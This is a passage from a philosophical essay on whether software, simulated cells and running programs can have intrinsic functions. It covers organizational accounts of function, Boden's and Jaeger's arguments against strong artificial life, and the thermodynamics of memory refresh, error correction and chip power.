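Durability also comes in degrees. In the feeding example, the required increase gets smaller as the reserves grow but stays above zero for any finite reserve. An animal with a thousand years of reserves would hardly need to eat today. Barandiaran could describe this as a very weak demand. Moreno and Mossio, who treat having a function as all or nothing, would have to say either that the animal's stomach keeps its function in full or that the function disappears at some level of durability.

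### Functions that outlast their bearer

Reproduction, already an awkward case for the 2009 definition, seems to be a counterexample to step 5. A male donkey's semen does nothing to keep him alive, and the foal it helps produce did not make the semen. So the semen meets condition C2 in the father and C1 in the foal, but not both in either animal.

Craig Delancey argued in 2006 that organizational theorists should accept two kinds of function, one for parts that sustain their bearer and one for parts that help produce new individuals with parts of the same type. Wayne Christensen and Mark Bickhard had instead treated species and lineages as larger systems that maintain themselves. Delancey objected that a species is hard to see as the same sort of system as an animal because it has no clear boundary or stable form.

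Saborido and colleagues still find it attractive to treat an ecosystem as self-maintaining, but unlike the 2009 paper, they don't make reproductive functions depend on such larger systems. They begin with a single animal. Its matter and shape change throughout its life, so we can say that its organization maintains itself only if we treat its body on Monday and its body on Friday as stages of one organization. They are stages of one organization because the earlier body passes its organization on to the later one through a material connection.

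A parent and its offspring also have a material connection, since some of the parent's cells become part of the offspring. Saborido and colleagues conclude that the two together are one self-maintaining organization, which lasts longer than either animal. Semen helps maintain that organization, and the organization produces semen, so semen meets C1 and C2 in the same system. On this view, a heart and a reproductive organ differ mainly in time scale.

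They also give a chemical reason for treating reproduction as a form of self-maintenance. Suppose that a simple protocell contains N molecules, makes new ones at the rate pN and loses old ones at the rate dN. Then

dN/dt = (p − d)N

If p is greater than d, the protocell grows and eventually divides, and if p is smaller, it disappears. It stays the same size only if the two rates are equal, which is unlikely by chance. So among early protocells, those that maintained themselves would mostly have been those that reproduced. This argument is less helpful for donkeys, because an adult donkey regulates its growth and can live for decades without reproducing.

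The 2011 proposal would also help with the bacterial spore, whose coat comes from a mother cell that then bursts. The mother cell and the spore are materially connected, so they can count as stages of one organization, in which the coat can have its function.

But nothing in the criterion limits the organization to two generations. The same material connections link the donkey to its great-grandparents and, eventually, to the first cells. Saborido and colleagues say that choosing between one animal and several generations is a matter of "zooming" and depends on what one wants to explain. The connections are real either way, but the verdict on a trait can depend on which of them one includes. A Pacific salmon, for example, stops eating on its way to spawn and dies soon afterwards. The journey is disastrous for the individual but essential for the organization that includes its offspring. Calling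 it functional thus requires choosing a system, and the theory was supposed to ground norms without such a choice. Bich describes the cross-generational proposal as possible but controversial.

### Artiga and Martínez's challenge

Artiga and Martínez argue in *The Organizational Account of Function is an Etiological Account of Function* that the 2011 proposal makes functions depend on history. An etiological account explains why a part is present by citing what earlier parts of its type did. The selected-effects account is the version that appeals to natural selection.

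Artiga and Martínez consider the semen of a particular donkey. That semen may not have fertilized anything yet, so its own effects can't explain why it exists. It exists because earlier semen helped the donkey's ancestors to reproduce. It helps to maintain the lineage only in the sense that semen has done so in the past, which is the kind of fact an etiological account relies on. They argue that their conclusion also applies to non-reproductive traits.

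Mossio and Saborido reply in *Functions, organization and etiology* that Artiga and Martínez have misunderstood closure. They say that the relevant system is not the lineage, and that closure describes how things depend on one another without regard to time. This is hard to reconcile with the 2011 paper, which describes parent and offspring as "a minimal lineage with two elements" and says that self-maintenance can be observed only over time. It is also unclear how closure can explain why the semen is there now if closure has nothing to do with time.

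Bich says that Mossio and Saborido accept that their account is compatible with etiological accounts in general, because it too aims to explain where a trait came from. They deny that it depends on natural selection, which seems right. In a population where every animal has always had exactly the same reproductive organs, selection never favoured these organs over any alternative, but they have still kept the organization going from one generation to the next. They have a function on the organizational account, but not on a selected-effects account that requires competition between variants. So even if Artiga and Martínez are right, the organizational account isn't the same as the selected-effects account.

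### What follows if selection is enough

Step 5 assumes, without support from the other steps, that only self-maintenance can supply a standard that no observer chose. The selected-effects account offers another source, a part's history of selection. If that account succeeds, the theory of function doesn't require thermodynamics, because a part's history of selection stays the same even if the system that now has the part needs no energy, builds nothing and never decays.

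The selected-effects account would allow parts of programs to have functions without any upkeep. Suppose an engineer starts with several hundred random programs and tests how well each one sorts lists of names. She deletes the worst and copies the rest with small random changes. After many rounds, most of the programs contain a routine that swaps two neighbouring names when they are in the wrong order. The routine is common because earlier copies of it swapped names and so got their programs copied. On the selected-effects account, the routine's function is to swap names, and a copying error that stops it from doing so makes it defective. That would still be true if the programs were stored on a disk and left unused for fifty years.

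The engineer chose the test, so the routine's function may only be assigned. But some programs evolve without anybody scoring them. In Tierra, which the ecologist Thomas Ray built around 1990, short programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processor time. The first program had 80 instructions. Parasites with only 45 soon appeared, which had lost the instructions for copying and used those of their neighbours. Ray set up the environment, but he did not choose parasites as a goal. If selection is enough for intrinsic function, some of the parasites' instructions seem to be good candidates for it.

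Trained neural networks are a less clear case. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. Training usually adjusts one network's weights repeatedly, in whatever direction reduces its errors. The weights thus have their present values partly because of what earlier values did, which resembles Larry Wright's loop. But there may be no population of competing networks, so whether parts of the network have selected effects depends on whether selection requires competing variants or only repeated correction of a single thing.

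*Artifacts and organisms* argues for a new etiological theory to replace the two that are commonly thought to cover everything between them, one based on selected effects for organisms and one based on intentions for artefacts. Evolved programs, for example, can be awkward to assign to either theory, because people make the computer and the rules while selection produces many of the details.

Organizational theorists have replies to the selected-effects account. Barandiaran thinks it risks circularity, because a trait seems to need a function before selection can favour it. This isn't very convincing, since selection could favour a trait for an effect that only later counts as its function. Bich reports a better argument, that natural selection presupposes organisms that can already survive and reproduce, so purposiveness may be a condition of selection rather than a result of it. This is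 plausible for animals and bacteria. But a stored program needs no organization of its own to survive until the next round of copying, so the argument gives no reason to deny functions to the engineer's sorting routine.

One objection to selected-effects accounts of function is that they don't describe what a part does now. This objection applies to programs as much as to hearts. If it is sound, a routine in an old program that is no longer useful has no function, however well it once worked. But that shows only that a function requires a current contribution, not that the contribution must be to the survival of something that would otherwise decay.

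### Purposes through regulation

Bich accepts that closure gives a system purposes in a minimal sense, because what the system does contributes to the conditions of its existence. But he thinks this leaves out how organisms adjust what they do. A bacterium doesn't make all its proteins all the time, because it lacks the room and energy and because some of its activities interfere with others. *Synechococcus*, for example, gets energy from light by day and turns nitrogen gas into a usable form by night, because capturing light energy releases oxygen, which is toxic to an enzyme needed to convert the nitrogen.

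Bich therefore wants to include regulatory control in the account of purposiveness. A regulator is a constraint that changes what other constraints do. His example is bacteria that need tryptophan, a building block of proteins. They can make it using five enzymes or take it in from their surroundings. When tryptophan is plentiful, two molecules of it attach to a repressor protein, which binds to the DNA and prevents the cell from making the enzymes. When tryptophan is scarce, the repressor comes off the DNA and the cell can make the enzymes again.

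For Bich, a regulator must do four things:

- It acts on other constraints instead of directly channelling the basic processes of metabolism.
- It comes from inside the system, through the activity of the constraints that it helps to regulate.
- It responds to conditions and can do different things depending on what it detects.
- Its effects on other constraints help to maintain the system.

A household thermostat responds to temperature and acts on a boiler, but the heating system didn't make it, and the thermostat's activity usually keeps a room warm without keeping the heating system in existence. The repressor protein, by contrast, meets all four conditions. Bich says that a system with regulators of this kind is teleological and also operates teleologically, because it selects among its possible activities in ways that keep it going.

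This proposal presupposes the physical requirement, because a regulator counts only if the system makes it and benefits from it. Regulation therefore can't replace self-construction or self-maintenance. If anything, Bich makes the requirement stricter, since he thinks closure also depends on regulation. A cell needs its basic constraints to make regulators, and it needs regulators to use those constraints at the right times. Barandiaran also doubts that the basic processes of any known organism would be stable without regulation.

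González de Prado and Saborido proposed a more permissive account in 2023. As Bich describes it, they consider regulation apart from the organization that contains it, and argue that regulators are teleological in their own right because they select between behaviours of the constraints they act on. Bich thinks this kind of purposiveness might complement the kind that comes from self-maintenance. If a regulator can have a purpose without contributing to self-maintenance, a thermostat could no longer be excluded just because somebody else made it.

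## Why a simulated metabolism is said not to count

Strong artificial life, or strong A-Life, is the thesis that a computer program could be alive. Its defenders think that life depends on how a system is organized, not on what it is made of, so a program with the right organization would be a living thing and not just a model of one. The thesis is about creatures that exist only inside a computer, not robots or cells that chemists might one day build from scratch. The thesis matters for function because if a simulated cell can be alive, it is hard to see why its simulated membrane couldn't have a function in the same sense as a real one.

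In *Is Metabolism Necessary?*, the philosopher Boden (1998) names two defenders of the thesis, Christopher Langton and Thomas Ray, and adds that many artificial life researchers reject it. Langton, who launched the field in the 1980s, called life "a property of the organization of matter" and hoped to create it in a virtual medium. Ray, who built Tierra, later set up a Digital Reserve across a worldwide network of computers, where self-copying programs could move between machines in search of unused memory. He saw this as an experiment in creating new forms of life.

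According to Boden, such defenders argue that virtual creatures are material, since computers are physical things that need energy, and that the criteria for life are abstract. One can define self-organization, reproduction and evolution without mentioning what anything is made of. Metabolism is the obvious exception on the usual list of criteria, so much of the dispute is about what it requires.

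### The 1974 model

In 1974, Varela, Maturana and Ricardo Uribe published what Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo (2007), in *Autonomy*, call the first model of an autopoietic entity. It takes place on a grid of squares, each of which is empty or holds one particle. There are three kinds of particle: substrate (S), which is the raw material, links (L), which are the building blocks of a membrane, and a catalyst (K). Particles wander at random into neighbouring squares, and they can change in three ways:

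- Composition: two substrate particles next to the catalyst join to make a link. K + 2S → K + L
- Bonding: a link can attach to at most two other links, so links form chains. L + L → L–L
- Disintegration: any link can fall apart at random into two substrate particles. L → 2S

A chain sometimes closes into a ring around the catalyst. Substrate can pass through the ring, but the catalyst and the loose links can't, so the ring acts as a membrane. Substrate keeps drifting in, and the catalyst turns it into new links. When a link in the membrane disintegrates, it leaves a gap. If a loose link drifts into the gap before the catalyst drifts out, it bonds to the two broken ends and closes the membrane again.

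The published rules were not enough to produce this repair. When Varela and Barry McMullin rebuilt the model in the 1990s, the loose links tended to bond to one another inside the membrane and get stuck there, so they couldn't fill gaps. The original program had a rule, missing from the 1974 description, that kept loose links from bonding while beside an intact stretch of membrane. Restoring that rule left enough links free to make repairs.

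In *The autonomy of biological individuals and artificial models*, Moreno, Etxeberria and Umerez (2008) credit the 1974 model with capturing some of the circularity of living systems. The catalyst makes the links, the links make the membrane, and the membrane keeps the catalyst and the loose links close enough together for repairs. But nothing in the model makes the catalyst. The programmers put it there, and it never wears out, so it fails condition C2 of the 2009 definition of function. A programmer could apparently fix this easily by letting the catalyst decay and adding a rule by which links make new catalysts. The model would then seem to meet all three of the definition's conditions, unless "self-maintaining system" has to mean a physical one.

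Varela himself did not end up supporting strong A-Life. Froese and colleagues, citing his 1997 paper, list him among the researchers who deny that computational entities can be autopoietic.

### A cycle that runs without fuel

The 1974 model tracks matter but not energy. Each link forms from two substrate particles and releases both when it breaks down, so S + 2L stays constant, where S is the number of substrate particles and L is the number of links.

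If someone made the model out of real chemicals in a sealed dish at a steady temperature, the mixture would settle into an equilibrium in which the catalyst splits links exactly as fast as it makes them, because free energy can't fall all the way round a loop. In the model, the catalyst only makes links, and they fall apart elsewhere by another route. Links therefore move outwards from the catalyst and substrate moves back in for as long as the program runs, without any source of energy. Real chemicals could keep circulating this way only if something such as a fuel drove one of the steps.

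In the 2004 definition paper, Ruiz-Mirazo and colleagues complain that computational models "tend to disregard" the material and energetic aspects of biological organization. They divide artificial life into computational models, robotics and test-tube experiments, and say that only the last is close to their own approach, especially if the experimenters don't use components from existing organisms.

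Leaving out energy also hides part of how a cell works. Moreno and colleagues distinguish the processes that build a system from those by which it deals with its surroundings, and argue that each kind depends on the other in any real autonomous system. A cell avoids bursting by pumping ions out through its membrane. Pumping takes work, which the cell can do only because a chain of reactions inside it is already running. Without the pumping, the cell would soon burst and those reactions would stop. The 1974 model has no such dependence, because the substrate comes in by itself and the membrane never has to pump anything out.

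The objection so far is that the models leave something out, which better models can fix. Moreno and colleagues say that more realistic simulations of chemical networks, including one by Mavelli and Ruiz-Mirazo, had begun to include energy. But Moreno and Ruiz-Mirazo think that no simulation, however detailed, would count as a real metabolism, so for them the problem is not only that the 1974 model is too simple.

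### What metabolism requires

Boden distinguishes three senses of "metabolism". In the weakest, to metabolize is to depend on energy for one's existence. Virtual creatures meet this condition, as Langton and Ray point out, because unplugging the computers would destroy them. But an active volcano also depends on energy, and nobody thinks it metabolizes.

In a stronger sense of metabolism, a creature has its own supply of energy, which it spends on its activities and has to top up. Many programs model this. In one from 1968, a simulated rat has to choose between looking for food and looking for warmth. But the rat's energy is only a number in the program, whereas W. Grey Walter's robot "tortoises", built around 1950, had real batteries and stopped every so often to recharge them. Boden accepts that robots like these could count as alive if metabolism meant only this.

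In the strongest sense of metabolism, a creature uses energy to build and maintain its own body as well as to act. Boden argues that this is what biologists mean by the term, since one of the main puzzles of biology is how bodies come to exist and last. Metabolism in this sense also requires more elaborate management of energy. A creature that took energy directly from its surroundings whenever it needed it would suffer from every interruption, like a computer that depends on a wall socket. Organisms therefore store energy, convert it into currencies such as ATP, and get rid of the waste.

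| | Virtual creature | Robot tortoise | Bacterium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depends on energy | yes | yes | yes |
| Spends its own store of energy | only in simulation | yes | yes |
| Uses energy to build and maintain its body | only in simulation, if at all | no | yes |

Boden treats metabolism as a defining criterion of life, and so concludes that strong A-Life is false. Her argument depends a good deal on what biologists mean by "metabolism". A defender of strong A-Life could accept that meaning and reply that virtual creatures are alive without metabolizing. Boden also says that metabolism in the strongest sense has to be biochemical, but she only needs to require a material body to exclude virtual creatures.

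In *Metabolism and the problem of its universalization*, Bergareche (Alvaro Moreno, cited by his second surname) and Ruiz-Mirazo (1999) base their objection on how metabolism works. They say that it has to be both a closed network that produces its own components and an apparatus for managing energy, though people tend to think of it as one or the other. They define it as the "recursive self-maintenance of controls" on the energy flows that a self-producing network needs to exist physically. Hexokinase is one such control.

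Bergareche and Ruiz-Mirazo conclude that "computational metabolisms" necessarily differ from real ones because they involve different causal relations and mechanisms. In a note to their 2010 paper, Ruiz-Mirazo and Moreno exclude purely computational autonomous systems, arguing that the construction of a system's parts is too closely tied to its use of energy for the two to be separated. A programmer can copy the pattern of production into a computer, but on their view the pattern isn't a metabolism without the energy it controls.

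Moreno and colleagues do not object to artificial systems as such. They say that if people ever made a truly autonomous system, we might call it alive, and that its being artificial would matter less than its being alive.

### Simulation and realization

Howard Pattee, one of the founders of the organizational approach, made the general point in a 1989 paper on theories of life by distinguishing simulation from realization. A simulation consists of symbols that stand for something else, and it is good if it represents that thing accurately. A realization is a material thing that performs the function itself. A crude glider made of wood and cloth can fly, which even an extremely accurate flight simulator cannot do.

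Some simulations also realize what they simulate. A program that simulates a pocket calculator really adds numbers, but one that simulates a rainstorm, in John Searle's example, gets nobody wet. Defenders of strong A-Life think living is more like adding, while Pattee and the organizational theorists think it is more like raining. The latter appeal to energy to explain why. If metabolism consists in directing physical energy into making physical parts, then a process that only represents this isn't a metabolism.

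Applied to functions, the argument looks like this:

1. A part has an intrinsic function only if it belongs to a system that keeps itself far from equilibrium and builds its own parts.
2. Such a system needs parts that direct physical flows of energy, and it uses those flows to make and repair the parts.
3. In a simulation, the simulated parts don't direct any physical flow of energy. The computer's circuits do.
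4. The simulated system doesn't make or repair the circuits.
5. So the simulated parts have no intrinsic functions.

Only premise 2 comes from thermodynamics and some chemistry. Premise 1 is the organizational theory of function with the physical conditions built in, and anyone who rejects those conditions can reject the argument at that point. Premises 3 and 4 are about computers. Premise 3 is much more plausible if the "simulated part" is the membrane that the program describes rather than the pattern of charges in the memory, since one can object that a running program is itself a physical thing.

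### Which flow stops when a membrane fails?

A small bacterium keeps a voltage of about 160 millivolts across its membrane, which separates charge in the same way as a capacitor. The amount of charge is

Q = CV

where C is the capacitance, about 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ farads for a membrane with an area of 6 square micrometres, and V is the voltage. This comes to about 10⁻¹⁴ coulombs, or 60,000 ions' worth. A single open pore can let through millions of ions a second.

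Protons normally return to the cell mainly through proteins that use their flow to make ATP, bring in food or turn the flagella. If the membrane tears, they go through the hole instead. Each mole of protons at first still gives up about 15 kilojoules, but all of it becomes heat and does no work. As ATP runs out, the cell can no longer make the fats and proteins it needs to close the hole. The intact membrane therefore channels a flow of protons that helps supply the energy to maintain the membrane itself.

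When the membrane in the 1974 model fails, a number in the computer's memory changes from the code for a link to the code for substrate. The catalyst may then drift away, and in time the rest of the membrane falls apart. But the processor keeps updating the same number of squares. It may use slightly more or less power, because different particles require different calculations, but the current still runs through the same wires and transistors. The simulated membrane never channelled a physical flow, so its failure doesn't interrupt one.

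A more realistic simulation could include the membrane's voltage. That number would fall to zero when the membrane tore, but the voltage supplied to the processor would stay the same. A programmer could also make the computer switch off as soon as the simulated cell died, so that a real flow of energy depended on a simulated membrane. But the programmer would have imposed that dependence, and could just as easily make the computer switch off when the cell was thriving.

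If someone unplugs the computer, the simulation stops even though nothing has gone wrong with the simulated membrane. The simulated cell depends on the flow of electricity but does nothing to sustain it. Convection cells in a heated dish likewise depend on a flow of heat that they don't sustain, although they do affect how the heat moves.

### Can a simulated cell maintain itself at its own level?

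A functionalist here is someone who thinks a thing is alive because of the pattern of causes and effects in it, whatever carries out that pattern. Functionalists can reply that this test checks for self-maintenance at the wrong level. In the 1974 model, deleting the catalyst makes the membrane disappear, and opening the membrane lets the loose links drift away and stops the repairs. These dependences are facts about what happens in the model, whatever an observer's interests are. So the simulated cell does maintain itself, as the glider arguably does, but at the level of squares and particles instead of volts and protons.

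The definition of autopoiesis partly supports this reply. A standard version requires the components to make the system a distinct unit "in the domain in which they exist", without requiring that domain to be physical. Varela's 1979 definition of autonomy is even looser, since it doesn't require the processes to make or destroy anything physical. Froese and colleagues report that some researchers require an autonomous system to be physical or chemical, while others accept that simulated entities can be autonomous within a computational world.

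The usual answer is that the simulated world exists only because a machine enforces its rules. In the 1974 model, the membrane holds the catalyst in because the program checks each move and rejects any that would take the catalyst through a bonded link. Without that check, the catalyst could pass through an unbroken membrane, since the links themselves have no power to stop it. A real membrane keeps ions in without such a check, because an ion would need a great deal of energy to leave the water and enter a layer of fat.

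The simulated cell in the 1974 model can repair its membrane, but it can't maintain the computer it runs on. The model's rules hold only while that computer has power and working circuits, and both depend on people. A functionalist may object that real membranes also depend on laws they didn't make, but the laws of physics don't need upkeep.

The objection has more force if the computer counts as part of the cell's surroundings. For Mossio and colleagues, a self-maintaining system need only act on some of the conditions it depends on. The simulated cell does this by keeping links near the catalyst. But it acts only on conditions that the program represents, while a flame melts real wax. Whether this disqualifies the simulated cell depends on whether an effect that exists only under a program's rules can count as maintenance.

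The answer about enforced rules seems to show that a simulated cell doesn't keep anything physical far from equilibrium by its own activity. The claim that only physical self-maintenance can give a system norms would still need a separate argument, as it did for the selected-effects account.

### Froese on death and the mind

Tom Froese extends the argument from life to the mind. In his 2007 review with Virgo and Izquierdo, he was fairly open to artificial systems. The three distinguished behavioural autonomy, a capacity for stable and flexible behaviour, from constitutive autonomy, in which a system produces its own identity. A robot can have behavioural autonomy even if a designer decided everything about what the robot is. They treated the two as dimensions for comparing systems, and set aside the question of which materials an autonomous system needs.

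In later solo work, Froese argues that computational theories can't explain why anything matters to anyone. He assumes from the start that having a mind depends on having a living body. Drawing on Jonas, he then claims that the possibility of dying is part of what it is to be an individual living thing, and that this possibility is the original reason things matter to it. A bacterium has to keep finding food or it will die, so food matters to the bacterium and doesn't just affect it.

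Froese argues that a computation is the same whatever carries it out. The rule that "true or false" comes out as true is the same on a laptop, on paper or in someone's head. In his view, a virtual creature is only a formal organization of this kind, so someone can recreate exactly the same creature after it disintegrates. He infers that it can't really die.

Carlos Gershenson, a computer scientist, argued that death is much the same for natural and artificial organisms, because the particular organism that disintegrated is gone even if one can easily make another with the same organization. Froese accepts this for real organisms, because a material thing is always more than a description of its organization. He denies it for virtual organisms, which consist only of that description. He therefore adds to precariousness the requirement that the loss be irrevocable.

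Thermodynamics supports only part of this. It explains why a body falls apart when its activity stops, and why this is so hard to reverse. It doesn't show that a virtual creature is identical to its formal organization. Someone who thinks of the creature as a particular run of a program on a particular machine can agree with Gershenson that the run is over for good even if another just like it begins. Thermodynamics also doesn't show that mortality is what makes things matter, or that a mind requires a living body.

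The requirement of irrevocable loss is stronger than Di Paolo's definition of precariousness, which is only that a system's processes would run down without one another. Suppose someone invented a machine that could rebuild a dead bacterium atom by atom. A living bacterium's enzymes would still break down if it stopped replacing them, and it would be strange if the machine made the bacterium's need for food less real. Froese could answer that the machine makes a new bacterium rather than bringing back the old one. But then virtual creatures are excluded because of the difference between a particular thing and its copy, not because of the physics of decay.

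### Jaeger on algorithms and agency

In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, the biologist and philosopher Jaeger (2023) applies the organizational theory to artificial intelligence. His main examples are large language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. He argues that they can imitate agency but can't have it, because an agent sets its own goals, and an organism's most basic goal is to stay alive.

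The thermodynamic argument relies on Kauffman's work–constraint cycle, which an organism has to keep going to stay far from equilibrium. Jaeger says that an algorithm, by contrast, can't expend energy to persist, because people can store it, erase it and reload it as often as they like without affecting its performance. This seems right about a stored program, but less obviously right about a running process, which loses its current state when the power fails.

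Jaeger accepts that computers can imitate the dynamics of autopoiesis, or self-production, and mentions cellular automata (grids like the Game of Life) and systems in which operations rewrite the program's own rules. He says that the AI systems of 2023 lacked this organization, however many layers or parameters they had. But he also doubts that a program with this organization would be alive, mostly for reasons that have little to do with energy.

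The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen used the mathematics of category theory to argue that any algorithmic simulation of an organism must be incomplete. The parts of an organism define one another in a circle, and Rosen thought that no algorithm could fully capture such a circle. If he was right, simulated organisms would fall short even if energy didn't matter. His proof is controversial, and Dominique Chu and Weng Kin Ho argued in 2006 that it contains a mistake. The thermodynamic argument doesn't depend on Rosen's proof, because even a perfect simulation of a cell would only represent the cell's flow of protons.

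Another reason given is that engineers keep software and hardware as separate as possible so that one machine can run many programs. Jaeger argues that a cell has no such separation. The enzymes that read its DNA are themselves made by reading DNA, and they work only after folding into the right shape, which depends on the chemical conditions in the cell and isn't spelled out in the DNA. He takes from Pattee and Joanna Rączaszek-Leonardi the point that running a simulation is almost "physics-free", since the same program gives the same results on very different machines. This argument is close to the requirement that a system build its own parts. But the separation is a feature of one kind of design, and Jaeger limits his conclusion to digital computers that store their programs.

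Jaeger also argues from the limits of formal problem-solving. He borrows a distinction from the statistician Leonard Savage between small worlds, where all the possibilities are known in advance, and large worlds, where they aren't. An algorithm has a fixed set of variables and rules, so Jaeger places it in a small world. An organism has to work out which features of a large world matter before it can solve any problem. Jaeger thinks no algorithm can do this in general, because it would first have to decide where to search for the relevant features, which is the same problem again.

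This argument is about what algorithms can do, so it can be tested by how well they cope with vague problems and unfamiliar surroundings. Their performance isn't evidence for or against the thermodynamic argument, because a program might be better than any human at working out what matters in a confusing situation and still do nothing to maintain the machine it runs on.

Jaeger's own example also weakens the argument from relevance. He says that a bacterium solves the problem because evolution has given it mechanisms that distinguish food from poison. But then the bacterium doesn't have to search for what is relevant, and it isn't clear why a program couldn't acquire similar mechanisms through selection or training. He replies that nothing would be relevant to the program itself, because it doesn't produce and maintain itself. That may be true, but this reply depends on the organizational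 argument, not on the limits of algorithms.

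## Whether a running program on powered hardware meets the conditions

A simulated membrane doesn't channel any physical flow, but the circuits that run the simulation do. Someone who thinks that software can have functions of its own may therefore do better to argue from the circuits than from the simulated chemistry. While a program runs, its instructions and data exist as electric charges in a machine's memory and processors. These charges direct real currents, and they leak away soon after the power fails. Many programs also help to keep themselves running, for example by saving their work or correcting errors. On this view, a running program, like a flame, needs a constant flow of energy and helps to maintain itself.

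This argument doesn't depend on whether a description of a metabolism can be a metabolism, so the usual objections to strong A-Life don't settle it. But it applies only to running programs, and the word "software" is also used for other things.

### Four things called software

Take the program that sorts names for an address book. "The software" could be any of these:

- The abstract program is the sequence of instructions, considered apart from any copy. Two laptops can run the same abstract program.
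- A stored copy is a particular pattern on a particular drive.
- A running process is the program while a particular machine executes it.
- The process together with its machine also includes the chips, power supply and fans.

The three physical conditions lead to four questions, because a system can be far from equilibrium without its own activity keeping it there.

| | Is it far from equilibrium? | Does its own activity keep it there? | Does it make its material parts? | Would it decay otherwise? |
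|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract program | no | no | no | no |
| Stored copy | no | no | no | slowly, but its activity makes no difference |
| Running process | yes | usually very little | no, though it rearranges charges | its state would |
| Process with its machine | yes | in part | no | its state would, but most of its parts would not |

The abstract program fails every test because it isn't the kind of thing that has a temperature or falls apart.

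A stored copy of a program is physical but needs no upkeep. A flash drive stores bits as electrons in a tiny insulated layer. To escape, an electron must cross a barrier of about 3 electronvolts, while its typical thermal energy at room temperature is about 0.026 electronvolts. The copy is therefore kinetically stable, as diamond is, and can last for years without power. Some electrons do eventually escape, but the program does nothing to hold them in.

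### Memory that leaks

A computer's main memory is usually dynamic memory, in which each cell has a capacitor that holds the charge for one bit and a transistor that acts as a switch. At about 10 femtofarads and about 1 volt, a full cell holds 10⁻¹⁴ coulombs, or roughly 60,000 electrons. A small bacterium happens to keep about the same charge across its membrane.

The charge leaks away through the switch and the insulation, so the voltage falls roughly as

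V = V₀e^(−t/τ)

where V₀ is the full voltage, t is the time since the last refresh and τ measures how well the cell holds its charge. The memory can't reliably read a 1 once the voltage has dropped to about half, which happens when t = τ ln 2. Before then, it has to refresh the cell by reading the bit and writing it back at full voltage. Manufacturers typically require this for every cell within 64 milliseconds, or about 16 times a second.

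That limit is set for the leakiest cells, and most would hold their data longer. In 2008, J. Alex Halderman and colleagues found that memory chips at about −50 °C lost less than 1% of their bits after ten minutes without power. At ordinary temperatures, though, a running process loses its state within seconds or minutes of losing power.

A running process usually does nothing to prevent the loss of its data as charge leaks from memory. A separate circuit, the memory controller, orders the refreshes that preserve the data, and it would preserve a page of random digits just as well. The process depends on these refreshes as convection cells depend on an external heater.

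But a program can take part in refreshing memory. On the original IBM PC of 1981, start-up software set the timer that triggered the refreshes. Reading a row of dynamic memory also rewrites it, so a program could do all the refreshing by reading every row often enough. If an engineer turned off the automatic refreshes and ran such a program, its refresh routine would be stored as a pattern of charges in the same memory, and it would preserve those charges by running. If it stopped, the charges would leak away and the routine would soon be lost.

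This self-refreshing program is probably the best candidate for software with a function of its own. The refresh routine persists because it refreshes the memory, which is close to Larry Wright's formula, and the loop runs inside one machine in the present. The routine can also fail by a standard that seems to come from the loop, because skipping a row would lose the row's contents.

### What the electricity pays for

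In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing a bit has a minimum cost in energy. Before erasure, the bit could be 0 or 1. Afterwards it can be only one of them, so its entropy has fallen by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Total entropy can't fall, so surroundings at temperature T must take in at least this much heat:

E = kT ln 2

At 300 kelvin this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

Real chips use far more energy than Landauer's minimum for erasing a bit. Nvidia rates its H100, a processor for AI and scientific computing, at up to 700 watts and about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which is about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation, or 250 million times the minimum. The comparison is rough because one operation can erase many bits, but even at a hundred bits per operation the ratio would be over two million.

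A working chip is therefore far from equilibrium, and any computer that keeps erasing bits must give off some heat. But this answers only the first of the four questions. Nearly all of the chip's 700 watts ends up as heat, and none of it goes into making transistors. A chip that worked at Landauer's limit would waste much less energy but would be no closer to building itself. A yeast cell uses about 2,000 phosphate bonds to make one molecule of hexokinase. These supply about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules, so the energy of a single operation on an H100 would be enough to assemble more than 4,000 copies of the enzyme.

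### What programs do to keep going

Stray particles and electrical noise occasionally flip a bit in memory. To correct such errors, many servers store 8 check bits with every 64 bits of data. Seven of them each record whether a different, overlapping group of bits contains an odd or even number of 1s. When one bit flips, the combination of groups that come out wrong identifies it, and the machine flips it back. With n check bits there are 2ⁿ combinations, which must cover an error in any of the 64 + n bits and also the case of no error:

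2ⁿ ≥ 64 + n + 1

At least seven check bits are needed. An eighth lets the machine detect two flipped bits but not repair them.

Error correction restores a pattern but doesn't repair the capacitors. If one breaks permanently, chips such as the H100 can switch to a spare row of memory. This is closer to self-repair, but the chip can't make more rows when the factory-built spares run out.

Checkpointing protects against bigger failures. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a process's state, from which a machine can start again. *AIReSim* (2026), which presents a simulator for planning AI clusters, counts checkpointing among the costly recovery techniques that frequent failures make necessary. If saving takes a time C and failures occur on average every M, a rule that John Young published in 1974 puts the best interval between checkpoints at about

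√(2CM)

If saving takes one minute and failures come every half hour, the best interval between saves is about 8 minutes. The job then spends about a quarter of its time saving its state and repeating work.

Checkpoints help a computation survive, but they also make it less precarious, since the saved copy, like a bacterial spore, can last for years without any activity. A crashed process can't restart itself, so a separate program or a person has to restart it. If the restart happens on another machine, it's doubtful whether the same process has come back. There may be no material connection of the kind that Saborido and colleagues find between a parent and its offspring, because no matter has to pass from the old machine to the new one.

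Control of voltage and cooling is a better example of upkeep because it affects the hardware itself. The power that a chip uses in switching is roughly

P = aCV²f

where a is the share of its circuits that switch in each cycle, C is their total capacitance, V is the voltage and f is the number of cycles a second. A control program that lowers both V and f by 10% cuts this power by 27%. It can also speed up the fans. Many kinds of wear depend strongly on temperature, and for a typical one (with an activation energy of 0.7 electronvolts) a chip at 90 °C wears seven or eight times as fast as a chip at 60 °C.

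The chip's temperature and the fan's speed affect each other, so the controller and the chip form a closed loop. *Conscious enactive computation* (2018) calls this general kind of feedback loop functional closure when discussing Mario Villalobos's argument that a Turing machine can determine its own behaviour. It denies that such loops amount to the organizational closure of living things, partly because computers don't build themselves. Mossio and Bich criticize cybernetics, the theory of control and feedback that began in the 1940s, on similar grounds. A feedback mechanism keeps some quantity within a range, but the thing it regulates must already exist. Cybernetics also doesn't distinguish a range that a designer chose from one that an organism needs to survive.

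### How stable is the hardware?

According to Moreno (2017), in *¿Qué significa hoy la idea de autonomía para la Biología?*, the constraints in artificial systems are very stable and come from outside, whereas those in a cell are highly unstable and the cell continually rebuilds them. The claim about stability seems less obvious for large computing clusters than for a laptop that has worked for years.

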